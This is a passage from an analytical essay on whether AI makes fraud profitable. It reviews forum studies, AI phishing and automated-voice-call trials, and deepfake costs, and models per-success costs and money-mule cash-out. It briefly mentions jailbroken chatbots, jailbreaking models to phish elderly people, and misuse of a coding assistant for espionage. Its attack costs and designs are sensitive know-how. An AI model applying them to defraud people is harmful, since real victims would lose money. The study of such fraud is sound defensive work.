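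Their evidence comes from a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark-web forums, covering over 15 years. They searched it for AI-related words and kept the threads begun since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This gave them 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025, and they later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290. Two researchers closely analysed about 3,200 threads from the first sample, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

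For part of the close reading, the researchers used a language model to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding. About 80% of its choices were relevant, but reading only those threads would have given a false picture, because other uses of AI were far more common in the random samples.

Most of these were low-profit schemes that already depended on automation. Forum users filled websites with generated text to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, wrote ebooks and conducted romance scams. AI let them produce more, but they did a surprising amount of copying, pasting and editing by hand. Some schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

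In early 2025, one romance seller described routinely answering customers with voice messages in a cloned voice. Customers who wanted more proof got a photograph with their name in it, and the seller made live video calls with a false face only in very specific cases. The seller was saving the most laborious fake for people who would not pay without it, much as Herley's model implies a seller should.

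In other areas Hughes and colleagues found little change. Coding assistants helped people who could already program, mostly with ordinary software. Novices got little from them and were better off with the ready-made scripts that had circulated for years. The researchers found no credible account of forum users discovering new software vulnerabilities with AI, and almost no discussion of agents that could run criminal servers or handle the cash-out. Interest in jailbroken chatbots, which have had their safeguards removed, faded after early 2024. Users complained that new ways around mainstream models' safeguards worked for a week at most, and the researchers believe this has helped prevent large-scale abuse.

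Coding assistants spread widely on the forums from January 2026, as they did in legitimate companies, and the gains soon became standard. As the market became saturated, prices for software work fell, and users announced finished projects and then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Romance scammers also reported saturation, as customers grew wary of chatbots or turned to them openly for company. Some forum members now advise charging more for conversations with a real person.

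Hughes and colleagues find traces of both scenarios but no transformation. They think AI is intensifying the existing service economy, mainly through bots, approach messages and social fraud, and they advise policymakers "don't panic". Sundriyal and colleagues find something similar on the dark-web forum they studied. Only 0.3% of the content mentioned AI, and 62% of those mentions were in the hacking community. In almost eight years, the bank-fraud community mentioned it three times and the laundering community five times.

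### Why closed groups may look different

Hughes and colleagues say that their forum data offer little direct insight into the use of AI to defraud companies, the category that includes insider-style attacks. When forum members discussed voice and video fraud against businesses, they mostly repeated news stories. The researchers suspect that this fraud goes on in more professional groups, which open forums don't capture.

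They still think the silence on the forums is informative, because in the past tutorials and sellers soon appeared for tricks that worked. That is persuasive for tools that many people would pay for, but much less so for a crew that has diverted a large payment with a cloned voice. The crew would gain little from publishing a tutorial and might lose a good method. By Herley and Florêncio's reasoning, the most profitable techniques are the least likely to reach an open market. We would therefore expect silence on the forums whether the technique failed or worked very well.

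Scam insiders described daily use of AI to Gressel and colleagues. This suggests quiet adoption, since the insiders worked in large, closed organisations that had no need to discuss their methods in public.

Rapid7 describes a more active market than the forum researchers do. Its report covers AI for drafting phishing messages, profiling targets, translating text and forging documents, and it calls deepfake services one of the most important neighbouring markets. But the two accounts partly agree, since Rapid7 also says that criminals have not adopted fully autonomous hacking as expected and that much of the market is hype. They differ most on novices. Rapid7 believes that AI lets less skilled people do more, whereas Hughes and colleagues saw little sign of it. They could both be right about different tasks, because a novice can send a fluent email without understanding why it is fluent but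 can't tell why a faulty program fails.

The most important claim in Rapid7's report is that sellers advertise face swaps, false selfies, altered documents and complete packages for passing the online identity checks that banks and other platforms use when someone opens an account. Criminals can then use the accounts to launder money. If these packages work reliably, synthetic impersonation helps with the bottleneck as well as the deception, because a group could create some of its receiving accounts instead of recruiting mules. Hughes and colleagues also saw forum users discuss using deepfakes to verify accounts. But an advertisement shows only that someone hopes to sell a package, and neither source measures how many accounts criminals have opened this way.

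Security firms protect customers, investigate incidents and monitor the criminal underground, so they can see things that academics can't. They also sell protection, and benefit when the threat looks frightening. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that victims and the press report almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, and argue that incentives encourage people to misrepresent very ordinary events. For example, a company that has lost money has reason to describe the attacker as brilliant. Rapid7's account is more credible than most because it warns of fake and overpriced services, which does nothing to advertise the company's products.

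AI laboratories have the most direct view of misuse because they can examine what users ask their models to do, including users who never post on a forum. They can't see how criminals use models run on their own computers, and they often won't know whether a fraud succeeded. In a November 2025 report that Hughes and colleagues discuss, Anthropic described cyber-espionage operators who used its coding assistant to coordinate ordinary open-source hacking tools on a larger scale. Critics pointed to a high failure rate. Because the case concerns espionage, it provides little evidence about whether a payment fraud would be profitable. Laboratories also have mixed motives, since a report of misuse is embarrassing but advertises how capable the model is and how closely the company monitors it.

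The forum researchers have no security product to sell, but they call their paper critical and openly scorn AI hype, which may make them more willing to accept that nothing much is happening. They do publish how they drew their samples, and other academics can apply for the data.

A laboratory, by contrast, chooses which cases to publish. It could help settle the question by reporting every quarter how many accounts it closed for impersonating suppliers or executives, and how many it checked to find them.

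## How well does synthetic impersonation work, and what does one attempt cost?

Herley's formula requires a success rate and a cost per attempt, and forum posts provide neither. Researchers have tried to measure both by sending simulated phishing emails and by having software call people. Most of this work concerns email. There is much less evidence on automated calls, and hardly any on whether live face replacement deceives people. Most of the email trials count a click on a link as a success, but a click alone gives an attacker neither usable access nor a payment.

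### Emails to 101 volunteers

The claim that AI phishing matches human experts comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered each of them $5, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each volunteer also gave an affiliation and a field of work. The researchers divided them at random into four groups and sent each person one email:

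- Ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down until email programs accepted it, got clicks from 12% of its group.
- An email by human experts got 54%.
- Emails that software researched and wrote without help got 54%.
- Emails by the same software, with a person checking and editing them, got 56%.

The experts wrote a single email, an invitation to apply for research work, and sent it to everyone in their group. The software wrote a different email for each person. The trial therefore compared individually tailored emails written by software with a good general email written by people.

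The groups were also small. The experts' email got 13 clicks from 24 people, and the fully automated emails got 14 from 26. With so few people, the true difference could be almost 30 percentage points in either direction. Both did better than ordinary spam, which got three clicks from 26 people, and that gap is too large to put down to chance.

Heiding had run a similar trial a year earlier. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which had 112 participants, emails written by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44%, while those written by people trained in psychological manipulation reached 79%. The gap closed in the later trial both because the software improved and because the human emails did worse.

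The time saving is clearer. The researchers prepared emails for four targets by hand, which took about 34 minutes per target, with about 23 spent on research and 10 on writing. The software did the same work for about four cents in model fees, and a person needed under three minutes per email to check and correct its output. The software's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% it had researched the wrong person. The volunteers were easier to find because of the details they supplied when they signed up.

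*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* is the 2026 journal version of this trial and the source of the estimate that automation can make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. It reports the same click rates for 101 participants, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

### Emails to 7,741 university staff

A much larger trial found lower rates. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig, which already ran phishing exercises for its staff. They searched the web for each of 7,741 email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Software used that information to write a personal email to 3,310 people. A senior researcher wrote another 100 by hand, with five minutes to read about each person and two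 minutes to write. Everyone else received a generic email written by a person or a model.

Personalised emails written by AI got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, and those written by people got clicks from 24.2%. Generic emails got clicks from about 4%, whether AI or a person wrote them. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate.

That comparison flatters personalisation. Most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, and more of those emails failed to arrive, which suggests that some of the accounts were dead or little used. But the researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

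| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not tried | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information, personalised emails did about one and a half times as well as generic AI emails and about twice as well as generic human ones. Each generic figure in the first three rows rests on only about 100 people, so the ratios are uncertain. Still, both ratios are well below the 4.5 that Heiding and colleagues found, which matches the older experiment that Herley cites.

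The lower ratio makes tailoring worth less. In the earlier payment-fraud example, a 4.5-fold improvement justified spending up to 70 cents extra per message, while a 1.5-fold improvement justifies up to 10 cents. Czybik and colleagues spent about three cents per email, including web searches and graphics card rental, so tailoring would still pay for itself if done by software, but not by a person.

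People with the most public information were the least likely to click on a personalised email. When the model had plenty of material, it paraphrased more and strayed from the facts in the profile, which made the emails vaguer. These people also clicked slightly less on the generic emails, so they may be more careful in general. Either way, collecting more information about a target does not necessarily help the attacker.

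The handwritten emails did much better than the automated ones. This need not contradict the tie in the smaller trial, because that trial could easily have missed a gap of 14 points and Czybik's researcher wrote each person a separate email. The software in the larger trial was also weak. For secrecy and privacy, the team ran small models on its own hardware, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a brief test. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, expects stronger models to get higher click rates, according to its statement *AI Goes Phishing*. That is plausible, since none of the email trials described here used a model released in 2026. Czybik and colleagues treat the 24% for handwritten emails as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but that is an odd limit, because the researcher had only seven minutes per person and the same few web pages.

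Speed matters more to an attacker than the quality of each email. The researcher could finish eight or nine emails in an hour and expect about two clicks. One graphics card produced an email every 45 seconds, or 80 an hour, enough to expect about eight clicks for roughly $2 in rent.

### From clicks to passwords

The result also depends on who receives the email and what counts as success. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 older volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked. The paper calls them compromised, but they had only opened a link. Counted by email, the rate was 12 in 268, or 4.5%, close to the rate for generic emails in Braunschweig. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI did better than an ordinary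 scammer would have.

Click rates differ a great deal between workplaces. Czybik and colleagues cite a trial by Weinz and others with 36,699 participants, in which emails written by language models got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. A generic message to a careless company can evidently get more clicks than a personal one to a university whose people are well trained.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared how about 9,000 employees of a large public university responded to human-written and AI-written lateral phishing emails, which appear to come from inside the organisation. Some employees entered data after clicking, and 34 of those who did answered a questionnaire about their reasons.

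Suppose an attacker sent a personalised email to everyone with a public profile at the manufacturer with 400 staff. If the Braunschweig figures applied, about 208 people would have a profile and about 21 would click. If, as a guess, one in five of those then entered a password, the attacker would have four passwords for about $6. That estimate is probably too high for a manufacturer, because less is written online about machinists than about academics, and multi-factor sign-in would make many of the passwords useless. But at $6, the attacker could accept a much worse result.

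### Details that help and details that hurt

Researchers can't easily send emails full of real colleagues' names to real workplaces, so some have asked people to judge such emails instead. For *Engineered Persuasion*, 180 working adults in the United States described their jobs, and a model wrote phishing emails to them based on those descriptions. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace, while the most detailed also used the person's name, job title and duties, a colleague's name and a shared project.

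For each extra level of detail, participants rated the email only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, but their odds of saying they would open the link rose by 28%. Those odds roughly doubled from the vaguest level to the most detailed. Accurate details about a person's role and routine helped. Wrong or vague details aroused suspicion, as did requests through an unusual channel. Participants knew that every email was fake and only stated what they would do, so the survey is better evidence of which details matter than of how many people would click.

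The ratings in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* probably overstate how convincing the emails would be to their targets. The researchers used Instagram posts from 200 people to generate 17,916 emails, then showed screenshots of 35 of them to volunteers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the AI emails an average of 2.75 for suspiciousness, while other volunteers gave real spear-phishing emails 4.44. But none of the raters was the person the email addressed. A typical email named between 17 and 50 people, places or organisations, and only one or two details came from the target's own posts. The model invented most of the rest, which the target might notice at once but a stranger couldn't.

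### Automated telephone calls

Telephone fraud has been hard to scale because a person has to make each call. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tests whether software can carry out the whole conversation in vishing, or voice phishing. The paper's system, ViKing, transcribes what the other person says, uses a language model to write a reply, and speaks the reply in a synthetic voice.

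The researchers paid 240 people, recruited online, to play a secretary at an invented company. Each secretary had a list of public and confidential facts and took three calls, one of which was an attack. The attacker posed either as a business partner who needed the chief executive's direct number or as one of the company's own staff, who was an IT specialist needing the secretary's password or a personnel officer needing their social security number.

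The attack succeeded with 124 of the 240 secretaries, or 52%. The result depended heavily on their instructions, which differed between four groups of 60:

- Secretaries who only had to behave professionally gave up the information in 77% of cases.
- When the instructions added that secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers, 58% did so.
- Examples of what counted as sensitive brought the rate down to 38%.
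- When the company had supposedly suffered such attacks before, and staff had a stated duty to protect its information, the rate was 33%.

Success also depended on what the caller asked for. About 61% gave out the chief executive's number, 50% the social security number and 44% the password. The password figure might have been higher with better software, because ViKing tended to interrupt people while they were spelling something out.

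An attack call lasted a little under two minutes on average and cost $0.39, whether or not it succeeded. The synthetic voice accounted for 72% of that, and the language model for about an eighth. These are 2024 prices for commercial services, and they include the phone connection.

Most participants said afterwards that they had quickly realised they were talking to an AI, but at least a third of all participants must have recognised the AI and still given it the information. Role-playing may explain some of this, since a real secretary has more reason to hang up on a suspicious voice.

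The trial also had no human callers, so nobody knows whether a practised fraudster would have persuaded more of the secretaries. ViKing used stock voices, so the trial measured how people respond to a plausible stranger and provides no evidence on the cloned voice of a colleague they know. Tang and Groh did test clones of particular people, but with recordings, so the clones didn't have to answer questions.

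Later work has not filled these gaps. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices in scam calls, notes that research on automated calls has mostly measured success, cost and the evasion of safeguards. It also describes a newer system that can remember earlier parts of a conversation and split a deceptive goal into steps, so it could presumably keep up a pretence for longer than ViKing's two-minute calls.

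### Live video

Face replacement takes little computing power. Firc and colleagues produced live fakes at 30 frames a second and 1280 by 720 resolution on a single computer. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes another method that works from a single photograph. At a higher resolution, it took 11 to 12 minutes to process a 10-minute video, slightly too slow for live use, but a lower resolution would fix that and also improve the quality of the fake. The researchers measured facial similarity to pick the best match for each impostor among 14 celebrities. In a few cases, a close match by this measure still looked poor, and they had to try other faces.

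Both studies were about detecting fakes, and neither measured whether a colleague on the call would be deceived or would do what the impostor asked. The samples were also tiny. Firc and colleagues had six volunteers from one broad ethnic group, two face-replacement tools and 24 faces to imitate. That is enough to show that the technique works on ordinary equipment but not to estimate a success rate, so anyone building an economic model that needs one for video has to guess.

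### The price of one attempt

An attacker's time needs a dollar value before it can be compared with model fees. Heiding and colleagues use either $34.55 an hour, the average wage in the United States, or $5.47, the average in Russia. The labor costs in the table are those wages multiplied by the times measured in the experiments. The video costs are based on an assumed half-hour call and a computer that rents for $2 an hour.

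| One attempt | Person's time | Cost at the US wage | Cost at the Russian wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored email by hand, as in Heiding and colleagues | 34 minutes | $19.60 | $3.10 |
| Tailored email by hand, as in Czybik and colleagues | 7 minutes | $4.00 | $0.64 |
| Tailored email by software, checked by a person | under 3 minutes | $1.60 | $0.28 |
| Tailored email by software alone | none | $0.03 to $0.04 | $0.03 to $0.04 |
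| Automated phone call | none | $0.39 | $0.39 |
| Live video call with a replaced face | 30 minutes | about $18 | about $3.70 |

Software cuts the cost of a tailored email by a factor of between 20 and almost 500. The range is wide because the saving depends on the attacker's wage and on how thoroughly they would otherwise have researched the target. An attacker who already worked fast in a low-wage country saves about 60 cents per email. Fluent English may matter more to such an attacker, but none of these trials measured its value.

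*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* gives an even lower figure, between $0.002 and $0.004 to generate a message. This seems too low for the most expensive model the researchers used, which would cost about 1.2 cents per message based on the amounts of input and output text and the prices they report. That model also produced a usable email in only 94% of cases, and the worst model in 60%, so an attacker would also pay for some failures. These corrections are large relative to the original figure but hardly matter in practice, because a cent is negligible next to what the attacker hopes to gain.

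The main costs lie outside the message itself. Heiding and colleagues add about a cent per email for sending addresses that spam filters don't yet distrust, and estimate that developing a system like theirs takes 260 hours. The four-cent figure also excludes any work after the click, such as answering a target who writes back with a question.

Video is the exception in the table because a person has to sit through the call. Each attempt costs about as much as a carefully researched handwritten email, not counting preparation. Video impersonation remains a non-scalable attack by Herley's definition, and an impostor would want to be fairly sure of a large payment before trying it.

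### What the trials leave out

None of these experiments required participants to change a supplier's bank details, so they don't measure how often a false payment request, the central act of BEC, succeeds. Click rates are a poor substitute because clicking a link is a single action, whereas an accounts clerk who gets a plausible email about new bank details may still have to fill in a form, get a second person's approval and ring the supplier.

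Several other features of the trials make the figures too high:

- Volunteers had less to lose. ViKing's secretaries were guarding invented secrets for a company that didn't exist, and had signed up to a platform on which they agreed to studies involving deception.
- Heiding's volunteers expected emails from the study and had supplied their own field of work. Many were students, for whom an invitation to join a research project is both normal and attractive.
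- Personalisation needs something to work with. In Braunschweig, nearly half the staff had no public information linked to their address, and the 10% rate doesn't apply to them.

Mail filters may stop fewer of these emails than one would expect. Czybik and colleagues had the university's mail system let their emails through, which should have raised the click rate, but its commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails they tested on it. Heiding and colleagues had more trouble delivering ordinary spam, which email programs blocked because other people had already reported its text or links. Filters are good at catching repeated messages, but software can write a new one every time. An attacker who reuses sender names or domains is still easier to catch.

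Other study design choices lower the figures. The staff in Braunschweig had regular training and knew a phishing exercise was coming. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people without such a warning clicked more often. In Heiding's trial, 41 of the 101 volunteers showed no sign of activity within a week, and some may never have opened the email. Heiding and Lermen sent several emails within a few days to people who knew they were in a study of email, which may have made them more wary.

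Researchers also hold back in ways that criminals don't. They usually send one message and stop, while a fraudster can reply, apologise for the confusion and try again the next day. Gressel and colleagues' experiment was an exception, giving the model a week of conversation to build trust. Ethics boards rule out the most upsetting pretexts, and no trial could use the contents of a real mailbox, which would supply the accurate details that make an email convincing.

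The large trials probably underestimate how many clicks a determined attacker could get from unwarned staff using current models, but their figures are likely to be far too high as estimates of how often an attacker could obtain a payment. ViKing comes closest to testing a payment procedure. Of the 116 secretaries who withheld the information, 48 said they weren't authorised to give it and offered to transfer the call or asked for an email to the company's general address, after which the software hung up.

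## What does each successful compromise cost the attacker?

An attacker's cost per successful compromise is everything spent on all attempts, divided by the number that succeed. For phishing it works out as

cost per success = (w·t + f) / (p·q)

- w is the hourly wage the attacker could earn elsewhere.
- t is the time, in hours, that a person spends on each email.
- f is the fixed cost of each email, such as model fees and new sending addresses.
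- p is the chance that the recipient clicks.
- q is the chance that a click leads to money.

This is the cost of deceiving somebody. It doesn't include the cash-out, which comes later in the chain and turns out to matter more.

### The profit model of Heiding and colleagues

Heiding and colleagues used these quantities to estimate how much a criminal would earn from the phishing in their 2024 trial. They print the cost per email as wt − C, where C is the fixed cost, but the minus sign must be a misprint. It would mean that emails cost less when their software costs more to run, and adding C instead reproduces their profits for handwritten and fully automated emails.

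The analysis uses an industry estimate of $136 for the payoff from one success. It found no credible figure for q, the conversion rate, so it borrowed one from legitimate marketing, where the median is 2.35% and rates range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. The attacker's time again costs $34.55 an hour at the high, American wage or $5.47 at the low, Russian one. A handwritten email took 30 minutes and one cent in fixed costs. An automated email took one minute of a person's time and five cents. Including that minute is more cautious than assuming that nobody looks at the email.

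The table gives the resulting cost per success, without cash-out.

| Share of clicks that lead to money | By hand, low wage | Software, low wage | By hand, high wage | Software, high wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $844 | $44 | $5,315 | $194 |
| 2.35% | about $215 | $11 | $1,357 | $50 |
| 7.9% | $64 | $3 | $404 | $15 |

At the middle conversion rate, both methods need about 79 emails per success because their click rates were almost the same. The cost per success differs only because automated emails are cheaper than handwritten ones, by a factor of about 19 at the low wage and 27 at the high wage. With a payoff of $136, handwritten phishing makes money only for a low-wage attacker with the highest conversion rate. Automated phishing makes money in every case except that of a high-wage attacker with the lowest conversion rate.

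The estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable seems to come from the most favourable of these cases. At the low wage and the highest conversion rate, the attacker earns $338.60 an hour after wages with software and $6.10 by hand. But profit per person emailed less than doubles, from $3.08 by hand to $5.64 with software. The attacker gets the 50-fold gain only with enough suitable new targets to fill every hour.

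The attacker also has to build the system, and the 260 hours of development cost $16,120 at a machine-learning engineer's wage of $62 an hour. At the low wage, an attacker would recover that sum after emailing 2,859 people if the conversion rate were high, 10,213 if it were in the middle and 54,123 if it were low. Attacking the manufacturer with 400 staff would yield about five successes, so an attacker who built the system for that firm alone would spend about $3,200 on development per success. This kind of automated phishing therefore pays only for someone who attacks many firms or shares the software with others who do.

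These break-even figures may be too high because they are based on a Russian wage for the attacker's emailing time and an American wage for development. If the developer also earned $5.47 an hour, the 260 hours would cost about $1,400 and the middle break-even point would fall to about 900 people. Coding assistants have probably also reduced the development time.

### How far the saving depends on the assumptions

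The half-hour estimate for a handwritten email is questionable, because the experts sent a single email to all 24 people in their group, yet the cost model counts 30 minutes for each recipient. Spread over the group, the half-hour comes to 75 seconds each, and the cost per success at the low wage drops to about $10, slightly less than with software. Heiding and colleagues reasonably doubt that a shared email would work on a larger and more varied audience, but the 19-fold saving applies only to an attacker who would otherwise have researched every target separately, not to one who sends the same decent email to a whole department.

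The much larger trial in Braunschweig also suggests a smaller saving from software. If the model uses that trial's seven minutes per handwritten email and its click rates (24.2% by hand, 10.0% by software), with everything else unchanged, each success at the low wage costs about $114 by hand and $60 with software, less than a twofold difference. Without the minute spent checking each automated email, the software cost per success would fall to about $21.

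The conversion rate divides both costs equally, so an error in it can change whether either method makes money but not the ratio between the costs. The rate could easily be wrong in either direction. A shopper has to want the product and pay for it, whereas a phishing victim may only have to type a password. But the password may not get past a second sign-in step, and the account may contain nothing of value.

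Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this inflates their profit estimates. Suppose each click requires ten minutes of follow-up, such as trying a password or answering a puzzled reply. At the middle conversion rate, one success takes about 43 clicks, so follow-up adds $39 to its cost at the low wage and $245 at the high one. The low-wage attacker using software would then spend $50 per success and still profit from the $136 it brings in. The high-wage attacker would spend $295 and lose money. If follow-up took more than three and a half minutes per click, that attacker would earn more at an ordinary job.

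### Adding the cash-out

These figures exclude the cost of getting the money out. Suppose that cost is a fixed $500 per success, whatever the method of attack.

| Cost per success | By hand | Software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wage, without cash-out | about $215 | $11 | 19 |
| Low wage, with $500 of cash-out | about $715 | $511 | 1.4 |
| High wage, without cash-out | $1,357 | $50 | 27 |
| High wage, with $500 of cash-out | $1,857 | $550 | 3.4 |

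The software is as cheap as before, but the attacker now spends most of the money on tasks the software doesn't do. At the low wage, free and perfect impersonation would cut the remaining $511 by only another $11.

An attacker would not spend $500 to collect $136. The calculation makes sense only for larger prizes, such as a diverted supplier payment, and $500 may be too low for those. A money mule who keeps 10% of a transfer, the commission in a standard example, costs $900 on a $9,000 transfer.

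Failed cash-outs, by contrast, raise the attacker's costs without changing the ratios in the table. If banks stop half of the payments, an attacker pays for two deceptions and two mules for every payment that gets through, so every figure doubles. Cheap impersonation makes it cheaper to replace a lost payment, but the replacement still needs another mule.

### Why stolen passwords were cheap

*Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) argues that the real limit on online fraud is getting the money out. Under Regulation E, US consumers who report an unauthorised electronic transfer within two days lose at most $50. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and untraceably, dishonest customers could move their savings to a secret account, claim fraud and have the bank reimburse them. Banks have not collapsed under such claims, so the paper concludes that they must be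 able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

A thief with a stolen password needs a mule to move the money. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) follows $9,000 through such a theft. The thief transfers the money from the victim's account to the mule's. The mule keeps $900, then goes in person to a money-transfer service and signs to send the other $8,100 abroad. When the victim notices, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule's account. The victim has lost nothing, the thief has $8,100, and the mule owes $8,100. In effect, the thief has robbed the mule, using the victim's money to make the request look like a real job.

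Mules are also hard to manage. A thief can't steal much from a mule who has little money, unless the mule's bank can be made to release funds that it will later have to claim back. A mule who receives too much at once may keep it. If the money moves through the account too fast, the mule's bank becomes suspicious and may call the banks that sent it, which alerts the victims weeks early. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer and that each mule was worth a little under $10,000 to the gang.

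Passwords, meanwhile, were plentiful. Florêncio and Herley cite one network of infected computers that yielded 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, that network alone would have needed 300,000 mules a year. They compare the situation to a large lake drained by a narrow pipe, where reducing the flow into the lake may not reduce the flow out. By the same reasoning, if there are already too few mules to empty the compromised accounts, using cheap impersonation to compromise more of them doesn't earn criminals more money.

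As further evidence, they cite the low price of stolen bank logins, which sellers offered at no more than about 5% of the balance, and phishers' preference for accounts from which money was easy to move. In 2007 about 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, which handled $12 billion that year, while the four largest American investment firms, with trillions of dollars under management, were the targets of less than 1% of attacks.

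The low prices are weaker evidence than they look, because Herley and Florêncio had themselves attributed them to dishonest sellers a year earlier. The choice of PayPal is stronger evidence because it concerns what criminals did. Research on spam supports the same conclusion. According to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), which reviews this research, a handful of banks processed the great majority of purchases from spam advertisements, and spammers found those banks far harder to replace than websites.

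### How much of this applies to companies

The argument concerns American consumers in about 2010. A false payment request differs from a stolen password because the company's own employee willingly sends the money, with full authority, to what looks like a supplier. Regulation E doesn't protect businesses, and the bank has followed its customer's instructions, so the company often bears the loss. The attacker still needs an account in somebody else's name, but no longer has to get round a rule that lets the victim reverse the payment. The theft then depends on whether the money has moved on before anyone raises the alarm.

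Attackers often don't end up with the money they steal, because banks block, reverse or freeze the transfers. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small organisations that Krebs had described, in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen. Those cases came from one journalist's reporting and may be unrepresentative, but the FBI now has figures for many more. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen funds when victims report quickly and supply full transaction details. In 2025 it handled 3,900 cases worth $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* puts the share at 61% for transfers within the United States, which implies about 52% for transfers abroad.

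These cases include other kinds of fraud, and the rate for all BEC is certainly lower. The FBI received 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025, more than six times the number of cases of all kinds that the team took on, and a victim who notices after a month has little hope of getting the money frozen. Even so, an attacker who has deceived a company faces a substantial risk of getting nothing.

One mule's account shows how quickly this risk grows. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri completing a property deal received an email apparently from the title company and wired more than $1.3 million to the account it named. The bank froze the money. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. In April a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried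 the payment, and the Oregon bank recalled it.

The fraudsters deceived a city government but lost the whole $6 million because they directed it to an account that a bank had already frozen. They may not have known about the freeze, or they may have had no other account that could plausibly receive so much.

### What cryptocurrency changes

Investment scammers have got round this problem with cryptocurrency. Victims are persuaded to buy it and send it directly to the scammers, who need no mule to receive a bank transfer, and no bank can reverse the payment. In the FBI's figures for 2025, 84% of the money lost to investment scams involved cryptocurrency.

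Companies don't pay their suppliers in cryptocurrency. Only 6% of business email compromise (BEC) complaints and under 3% of BEC losses, $84 million of $3.05 billion, had any link to it. In the FBI's chart of payment methods, one method accounts for 86% of BEC transactions, and given those loss figures it can only be wire and other bank transfers. An accounts clerk who has paid a supplier by bank transfer for ten years would probably question a request for bitcoin, however well the caller imitated the supplier. The attacker therefore still needs a bank account to receive the payment, and cryptocurrency becomes useful after that.

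Launderers have since become faster and more numerous. Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency tracing services, estimated in a 2026 report republished by Asia Times that criminals laundered more than $82 billion through cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language networks, which advertise largely on the messaging service Telegram, handled $16.1 billion of it. The company benefits if laundering looks like a large problem, but it also has better data than almost anyone.

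The report gives some idea of what cash-out now costs. Some services in these networks sell cryptocurrency that they openly describe as criminal proceeds at 10% to 20% below the normal rate, which compensates buyers for the risk of seizure. One operator who moves money in person charged an extra 30,000 yuan (about $4,220) for long trips and took same-day jobs only if mules were available.

Suppose an attacker diverts $50,000, gives a mule 10%, converts the rest into cryptocurrency and sells it at a 15% discount. The attacker keeps $38,250, so cashing out costs $11,750. Tricking an accounts team into paying $50,000 surely takes more than 79 emails. But even if each success cost ten times as much as in Heiding and colleagues' model, software would save a low-wage attacker only about $2,000.

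Laundering is slower when it involves more human work. Automated services that sell tainted cryptocurrency cleared their largest transfers in 1.6 minutes on average in late 2025, and took 236 days from their first known payment to handle $1 billion. Mule networks took 1,277 days to reach the same total. According to Chainalysis, they "remain predominantly manual", because each recruit has to move the money through a personal account or digital wallet. Diverted business payments have to pass through these networks, so they depend on the part of laundering that has sped up least.

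Enforcement seems to move this trade around more than it reduces it. The Record reports that sellers carried on elsewhere after the United States sanctioned Huione Group, a Cambodian company whose platform hosted many of them, and Telegram removed some of Huione's channels.

### How many mules there are now

Mules are presumably less scarce than they were in 2010, since banks are finding so many of them. In India, where the count is best documented, the authorities identified 376,386 accounts that had directly received stolen money between May 2023 and July 2024, according to *Cyber Slavery Infrastructures* (2025). By July 2026 the total was about 2.7 million, according to *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026), a news agency's article on a report by BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks. BioCatch attributes part of the growth to crackdowns on scam centres in Southeast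 Asia, which led criminals who target Indians to use local accounts instead of foreign ones.

The sevenfold rise overstates the growth in supply because the later total is cumulative and Indian banks have been looking much harder for these accounts. It is also a poor measure of how useful each account is. According to BioCatch's report, identifying these accounts prevented fraud worth 95 billion rupees, which is about 35,000 rupees, or a few hundred dollars, per account. That amount resembles the small, frequent payments of consumer scams. Accounts that can receive $50,000 from a foreign company without raising suspicion are probably much scarcer.

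Recruiters have asked almost half of young adults in Ireland for the use of their accounts, according to The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026), and a significant share of those aged 18 to 34 would consider agreeing. Yet the accounts that Irish banks caught had moved only a little over €7 million in a year, about the size of the single payment from Oregon. Undetected accounts must have moved more, but the figures still suggest that attackers are short of accounts that can move a large sum without being caught, rather than of people to ask.

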